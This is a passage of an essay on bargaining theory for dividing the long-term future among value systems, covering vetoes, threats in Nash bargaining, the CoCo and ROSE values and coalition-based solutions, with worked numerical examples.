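### A veto, an idle share or a say in how others act

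A commenter on John's essay about Nash bargaining for the long-term future pointed out that if the default is no future, it is hard to find any bargain with antinatalists, and asked whether the idea was to exclude obstinate minorities. In reply, one person conceded that the rule would require sacrificing either some people or some of its desirable properties.

A supporter of the veto can say that C isn't asking for anything except that A leave the universe as it is. People who will exist only if A goes ahead can't consent to the suffering some of them will experience. On Benatar's asymmetry, people who never exist lose nothing. Waiting also keeps most options open, since people can settle an empty galaxy later but can't undo the suffering in a settled one.

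The main argument against the veto is that it doesn't depend on how many people hold the view. Treating an empty universe as the neutral starting point gives C its ideal outcome before bargaining begins and lets one objector among ten billion people stop all the others. Supporters of A have no similar veto over leaving the universe idle, although they think this would waste nearly everything that could have been good.

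A veto might not even help C. If an AI will otherwise use all the resources in a way that A finds worthless, and a veto would leave them all idle, then A gets nothing either way and has no reason to help stop the AI. Without A's help, C may end up with its worst outcome. An agreement that lets A use half the resources gives both a reason to cooperate.

C could also give up its veto in return for something else it values. Suppose A can offer C a concession worth 0.2 to C and lose nothing by it. If only full-harm use is possible and A uses a share x of the resources, A gains x and C gains 0.2 − x compared with an empty universe, so A uses 10 percent. If low-harm use is possible, A uses everything in the low-harm way, and C is still 0.1 better off than with an empty universe. Real antinatalists might accept a deal like this because they also care about other things, such as their own lives and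 friends. A strict negative utilitarian couldn't, because for them no concession can make the future better than an empty universe.

Giving C a share of the resources to leave idle treats it more like the other value systems. An owner may leave land wild, and *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people can already pay to protect a plot of the Amazon from deforestation. C's share depends on its weight, so a view with a weight of 1 percent keeps 1 percent of the resources idle. Supporters of A may still regard this as a waste. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives large nature preserves in space a value of zero, below even the weakly positive value of personal consumption.

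An idle share suits some objectors much better than others. If someone wants only 10 percent of the universe to remain untouched, A can use the other 90 percent and both are almost completely satisfied. This person doesn't block use even when the baseline is the empty universe, because they lose nothing until A touches the last 10 percent. An idle share does much less for someone who wants to prevent suffering, because a peaceful galaxy doesn't make up for one full of suffering.

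A say in how others use their resources is worth more to that person. Suppose C has a weight of 1 percent, A has a weight of 99 percent, and each view's baseline is its own worst outcome. If only full-harm use is possible, 1 percent of the resources stay idle, and the utilities are 0.99 for A and −0.99 for C. If low-harm use is also possible, the Nash solution applies it to 10 percent of the resources and leaves 90 percent in full-harm use, and the utilities are 0.99 for A and −0.91 for C. A gives up the same amount in both cases, but C prevents nine times as much harm in the second.

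If C owns its 1 percent, it can influence how resources are used by trading. It could let A use that share if A switches some of the total to low-harm use. C gains if the switch covers more than about 1.1 percent of all resources, and A gains if it covers less than 10 percent. Tomasik proposes something similar for himself. He has serious reservations about human space colonization but is willing to let others pursue it, and hopes they will consider safeguards against suffering in return.

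Critics can object that this approach lets C interfere with how others use their own shares. If a minority may restrict the majority's projects because it finds them bad, the majority may claim the same right. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that a majority could ban things that it doesn't particularly value but that are very important to a minority. Giving C a say also encourages threats, since A could plan a more harmful use just to be compensated for giving it up. Defenders can reply that C's objection concerns harm to others, which most societies accept as a reason to limit what owners do. But this reply works better for suffering than for the loss of an untouched landscape that nobody will ever visit.

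Enforcement is harder too. A distant observer could probably tell whether a galaxy is idle, but checking that the minds in a settled galaxy aren't suffering requires inspectors. Tomasik asks what would stop the inhabitants from destroying the inspectors, and notes that a round of negotiations across the Virgo Supercluster would take about 110 million years. He suggests placing supporters of every faction in each galaxy so they can keep one another in check. Before anyone leaves, the factions could also agree on a single compromise to spread everywhere, so that nobody could cheat by settling more than their share. But he doubts that minds that keep learning for billions of years would still have their original goals.

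## Threats, unjust defaults and baselines used only as a floor

If A plans a more harmful use of resources just so that C will offer it something to stop, A is making a threat. Parties whose views both favor using the resources can also threaten each other. Whenever a rule measures gains relative to the outcome without agreement, a party can raise its share by making that outcome worse for others than for itself.

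Suppose A and B have equal weights, and each would get the equivalent of 30 percent of the resources if talks failed. The baseline is d = (0.3, 0.3) and the split is 50/50. A now announces that it will sabotage B's projects if talks fail, which would lower A's payoff by 0.05 and B's by 0.25. The baseline moves to (0.25, 0.05), and by the share formula A gets 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.05)/2 = 0.6. As long as B signs, A doesn't have to carry out the sabotage and loses nothing by threatening it.

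With equal weights, A gains half the difference between B's loss and A's own loss. With other weights, A's share changes by w_A times B's loss minus w_B times A's loss. If A's weight is 0.9, a threat benefits A when B's loss is more than a ninth of A's, but if A's weight is 0.1, B's loss has to be more than nine times A's. Parties that already have a large weight can therefore gain from a wider range of threats.

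B can answer with the same threat. The baseline is then (0, 0) and the split is 50/50 again, but a breakdown would be much worse for both. If talks have a 10 percent chance of failing, each side can expect 0.45, down from 0.48 before either made a threat.

### Nash's model of chosen threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory to situations where players can threaten each other. In the first stage of his model, each player independently chooses a threat, and the result of carrying out both threats becomes the disagreement point. In the second stage, the players receive the Nash solution measured from that point, so they choose their threats for the effect on the final agreement.

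For A and B, the first stage looks like this:

| | B threatens nothing | B threatens sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens nothing | d = (0.3, 0.3), A gets 50% | d = (0.05, 0.25), A gets 40% |
| A threatens sabotage | d = (0.25, 0.05), A gets 60% | d = (0, 0), A gets 50% |

Threatening sabotage raises A's share by 10 points whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both make the threat. But if talks broke down, each would be 0.05 better off not committing sabotage, whatever the other did.

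*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) explains why the model gives a definite answer. The second stage always ends on the Pareto frontier, so any threat that improves one player's outcome there worsens the other's. Nash proved that this contest has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the players the same payoffs. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* allows more than two players, and every group of them chooses a joint threat.

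The model's weak point is that nobody wants to carry out a threat like A's once talks have failed. Nash assumes that the players are committed to their threats, but *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* (1993) points out that committing is voluntary in principle.

Abreu and Pearce offer a way around this. In their model, two players keep affecting each other's payoffs while they negotiate, as two countries do before they sign a treaty on pollution. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. An ordinary player can imitate a stubborn one by demanding the share that Nash's threat model gives her, accepting nothing less, and carrying out her threat in every round until the other side concedes. This guarantees her almost exactly that share when stubborn types are very rare. Without stubborn types, nearly any efficient split could be an equilibrium.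 Their later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, adds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a long relationship than in Nash's single encounter.

The result depends on contracts that bind the players for the rest of the game. It also gives a party a reason to start hurting the other before the talks fail, which matters for the repairs below.

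### What executed threats could cost

In Nash's model, the players understand the situation perfectly and always settle, so nobody carries out a threat. In practice, one side might misjudge the other or refuse on principle to give in. The other side might then carry out its threat to protect its reputation.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats the possibility of threats as a serious objection to relying on trade between value systems. An ordinary trade leaves both sides better off by their own standards, but a threat may not. In the paper's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources for something he considers worthless. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never been there.

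Even a few executed threats could do more harm than trade does good. Suppose trade raises the value of the future from 0.5 to 0.7 on some view, but 1 percent of all resources go into carrying out threats against that view. If the worst use of a unit of resources is 50 times as bad as the best use is good, these threats subtract about 0.5, more than twice the 0.2 gained from trade. If it is only 20 times as bad, the loss equals the gain.

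Suffering-focused views weigh bads this heavily, and so do views that limit only how much good things can add. Even on a view that weighs goods and bads equally, the same resources might be able to produce more bad than good. Forethought also considers views that total goods and bads separately and limit both totals equally. The universe is so large that the goods and bads in a small fraction of it could reach both limits, so the future would be worth zero at most.

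The argument doesn't depend on anyone carrying out a threat. Forethought suggests people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion by giving in every time. But it doesn't estimate how often threats would occur or fail, and says it hasn't looked into the subject in depth. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could make them more likely. The argument is therefore a stronger case for putting a lot of resources into preventing threats than for any prediction about them.

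### Should threats count?

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), objected to letting threats determine a fair division. In an example he took from Richard Braithwaite, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in neighbouring rooms. Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's solution gave him more evenings to play. Rawls replied that the extra evenings only reflect Matthew's threat advantage, and that a theory of justice needs a starting point that is morally acceptable in itself.

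David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) kept the bargaining but excluded from the starting point anything a person had gained by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. His reason was partly practical. If slaves agree to keep serving their masters in return for an end to coercion, they have no reason to honor the agreement once the coercion stops.

Under Gauthier's rule, A's sabotage doesn't count, so the baseline returns to (0.3, 0.3). The rule also applies to defaults that are unjust without any new threat. Suppose d = (0.6, 0.1) because A once seized resources worth 0.3 from B. The Nash split gives A 75 percent. Undoing the seizure moves the baseline to (0.3, 0.4) and reduces A's share to 45 percent.

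Sabotage clearly leaves a party worse off than it would be if the other party did not exist. This comparison is less helpful when nobody owns the resources yet. If A and B want the same galaxies, each would have more if the other did not exist, so each could accuse the other of making it worse off. Settling that dispute requires some view about who is entitled to what, just as the own-share baseline does.

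The realist reply is that a party can walk away if the rule doesn't account for its strength. If A still holds what it seized and can expect 0.6 by refusing, it won't accept 0.45, however just that division is. A commenter on an online essay about threats similarly argues that the baseline should be what actually happens when bargaining breaks down, because otherwise the parties may prefer a breakdown to the agreement. The commenter concedes that nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid, and suggests learning from cases in which bargaining has failed. If the universe is divided only once, there would be no earlier cases to learn from.

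This reply defends A's seized resources much better than it defends A's sabotage. If A rejects an equal split and carries out its sabotage, it ends up with 0.25. B can therefore ignore the threat without giving A any reason to leave, unless A has found a way to commit itself to carrying it out.

Strong parties may also agree to rule out certain threats. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, argue that strength in conflict should determine the whole agreement, but note that even countries at war limit their fighting, and some refrain from bombing civilian targets or using especially harmful weapons. Such limits can hold because the other side would notice a violation and respond. Forethought is less confident, since it isn't obvious that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that the system would last.

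### A baseline without spite

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the essay by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor that prompted the realist comment, argues that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing crueler weapons. The CoCo value is a rule for parties who can pay each other. It chooses the outcome with the largest total payoff, then adjusts the payments according to how a fight would go if each side tried to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. If one player gains an option that it doesn't care about but the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first player can demand $500.

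Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that gaining options never makes a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, a sensible opponent swerves. If that driver then gets a steering wheel, the opponent will demand that the driver sometimes swerve, so the new option makes the driver worse off. Paying someone whom nature forces to hurt you can be sensible, but that doesn't mean you should pay someone who could choose not to hurt you.

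Diffractor therefore proposes a baseline in which each side chooses the fallback that maximizes its own payoff after a breakdown, given the other's fallback. The two sides then split the surplus equally. In the sabotage example, each side does better by not sabotaging, whatever the other does, so the baseline is (0.3, 0.3) and the split stays at 50/50. This stops any threat that a party would regret carrying out.

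Harm that serves the party's own interests still counts. If A would build on a river upstream of B because that is the best site for A, and this would deprive B of water, B's loss remains in the baseline. Harm done out of spite also counts. If A comes to enjoy sabotage enough to raise its payoff from it by 0.06, sabotage is worth 0.31 to A, compared with 0.3 for leaving B alone. The baseline then moves to (0.31, 0.05), and A gets 63 percent. A commenter on the essay makes the general point that this repair gives parties an incentive to change their preferences before they bargain, but doesn't consider the argument very strong.

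The same commenter questions whether the excluded threats are empty. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance might decide to go straight in Chicken because it expects this policy to bring the best results. Anyone who ignored its threat would then be wrong about what it will do.

Diffractor admits two further problems, the first being that there can be many fallbacks of the right kind. Suppose A and B can each advance into a disputed region or hold back. If only A advances, they get (0.6, 0.1). If only B advances, they get (0.1, 0.6), and if both do, they get (0, 0). If both hold back, they get (0.3, 0.3), but each would then prefer to advance. "A advances and B holds back" and the reverse both qualify as fallbacks. The first gives A 75 percent of the resources and the second 25 percent. A coin toss between them also qualifies, since neither side would want to deviate after seeing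 the result, and this gives 50/50. The repair removes the threats, but A's share could still be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent.

The other problem arises when there are more than two parties. How much a group can get by itself depends on whether the outsiders fight one another or join forces, and Diffractor finds no obvious way to choose which to assume.

### The ROSE value

The same writer later proposed the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), which gives a definite answer for two parties who can pay each other.

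The method imagines that A acts first and that B then does whatever is best for B. A can pay B just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead. The most that A can extract this way, E_A, is the best total after A's action minus what B could get by pleasing itself. The method then reverses the order to find E_B. If T is the best total overall, A receives

**(T + E_A − E_B)/2**

and B receives the rest.

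Suppose B has a project worth 10 to B and nothing to A. B could change it so that it is worth 5 to B and 4 to A, which would lower the total from 10 to 9. A can only pay, so E_A = 10 − 10 = 0. If B goes first and keeps the project as it is, B extracts 10 − 0 = 10. A therefore gets (10 + 0 − 10)/2 = 0.

Suppose A also has a weapon that destroys 7 units of B's utility whatever B does. If A uses it, the best total and the most that B can get by pleasing itself both fall to 3. The difference is still zero, so A gains nothing. A does better with a weapon that strikes only if B keeps the project as it is. B's best response is then to change the project, which gives B 5 and a total of 9. A can extract the difference of 4, so it receives (10 + 4 − 10)/2 = 2.

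| A's weapon | A's payoff under the CoCo value | A's payoff under the ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Destroys 7, whatever B does | 3.5 | 0 |
| Destroys 100, whatever B does | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys 7, only if B keeps the project as it is | 3.5 | 2 |
| Destroys 100, only if B keeps the project as it is | 4.5 | 2 |

The ROSE value completely stops unconditional threats, in which one side threatens to destroy value whatever the other does. Conditional threats still benefit the side making them, but the gain depends on how much that side would benefit if the other gave in, and threatening greater harm doesn't raise it further. If both sides could make perfect conditional threats, the result would be roughly a coin toss over who gets everything.

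The related rule for bargaining problems uses the default only to cap what each side may ask for. With d = (0.25, 0.05), A can ask for up to 0.95 and B for up to 0.75, which would leave A 0.25. The agreement is halfway between these two outcomes, so A gets 60 percent, as under the Nash solution, and A's original threat still works. But suppose the default would bring suffering worth −10 to B and nothing to A. The Nash solution gives A everything, while this rule gives each side half, because A cannot ask for more than the whole unit. A party therefore gains nothing more by making the other's fallback worse than having no resources.

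One reader objected that the ROSE value treats honest producers badly. If a baker has already baked a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away, Alice pays just one cent. The baker could avoid this by making a contract before buying the ingredients. Value systems could similarly agree on terms before anyone invests in the resources to be divided, but this is not always possible.

### The default as a floor

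A simpler way to weaken threats is to stop subtracting the default from each party's payoff. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) contrasts the usual Nash solution with a formula that maximizes x_A · x_B subject to x_A ≥ d_A and x_B ≥ d_B. This formula measures gains from a separate origin, here (0, 0), and uses the default only as a floor.

In 1989, the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton defended this rule, which they called "deal-me-out", with both theory and experiments. Their argument, which Ray and Vohra quote, is the same as the earlier one about walking out of talks. A threat to leave is credible only if leaving gets a party more than staying.

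With equal weights, the two rules give A the following shares:

| Default for A and B | Default as origin | Default only as floor |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 50% | 50% |
| (0.25, 0.05), after A threatens sabotage | 60% | 50% |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 70% | 50% |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 75% | 60% |
| (0.5, −0.3), if B dreads an AI takeover | 90% | 50% |

A now gains nothing from sabotage, and B no longer gets fewer resources for fearing the default more than A does. The floor also still satisfies the participation argument, since A gets 0.6 if it could get 0.6 by leaving.

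Threats still work against a party that relies on its floor. If d = (0.1, 0.6), B gets 60 percent, but A can reduce this to 50 percent by threatening to destroy 0.1 of B's outside option. A party whose default is already above 0.5 also has a stronger reason to raise it, because each extra 0.01 increases its share by the full 0.01, twice as much as when the default is used as the origin. Below 0.5, an extra 0.01 does not increase its share.

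Using the default only as a floor reduces the reward for past injustice but does not remove it. In the example where A seized 0.3 from B, the seizure raises A's share from 45 to 75 percent when the default is the origin, and from 50 to 60 percent when it is only a floor. Someone who accepts Gauthier's objection would still want to correct the floor, and would still have to explain why A should sign the agreement.

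The floor also needs an origin, and choosing one raises the same dispute as choosing a baseline. Ray and Vohra distinguish a party's payoff when nobody has made any arrangement from its payoff when it goes off alone. Only the second is a floor. They point out that if the two are the same, the floor formula conflicts with the principle that relabelling a utility scale shouldn't change the result. The origin therefore has to be an actual outcome, such as the empty universe or the worst point, and whoever picks it must defend that choice.

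If the origin is what the parties receive while talks continue, they can influence it too. The players in Abreu and Pearce's model hurt each other during the negotiations, not after them. This harm changes the origin, so using the default as a floor does not protect against it. A fixed origin, such as the empty universe, does protect against it but brings back C's veto. Ray and Vohra exclude such cases by assuming that some feasible outcome is better than the origin for everyone.

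### Threats by groups

Ray and Vohra's theorem concerns groups that might leave and make a separate deal. A group blocks a proposal if it can offer all its members more. Ray and Vohra show that, under their axioms, the solution maximizes the product of gains over the individual disagreement payoffs among proposals that no group blocks. They never subtract a group's threat from anyone's payoff.

The result relies on a new axiom about proportional increases. Suppose the rule prefers x to y and no group blocks either. Then there must be some way to multiply each party's payoffs by a number above 1, without changing the threats, so that the rule still prefers the scaled-up x to the scaled-up y. Growth that moves everyone further from the threats shouldn't always reverse the choice.

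A group must also respect the threats of smaller groups within it, which limits what it can credibly promise its members. When the sets of feasible payoffs are convex, as they are if lotteries are available, each group's only relevant threat is its own ordinary Nash solution.

This helps the third view, which had no chance of prevailing by itself. With d = (0.5, 0.1, 0), the three-way Nash split was roughly 63/23/13, but A and B could prevent an AI takeover without the third view and divide everything 70/30. They block the three-way split because both would gain from this separate deal. If a division already gives A at least 70 percent or B at least 30 percent, one of them has no reason to leave, so they don't block it. Of these divisions, 70/20/10 and 60/30/10 tie for the highest Nash product. The third view gets 10 percent in both, rather than nothing, because a division has to match the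 separate deal for only one of A and B.
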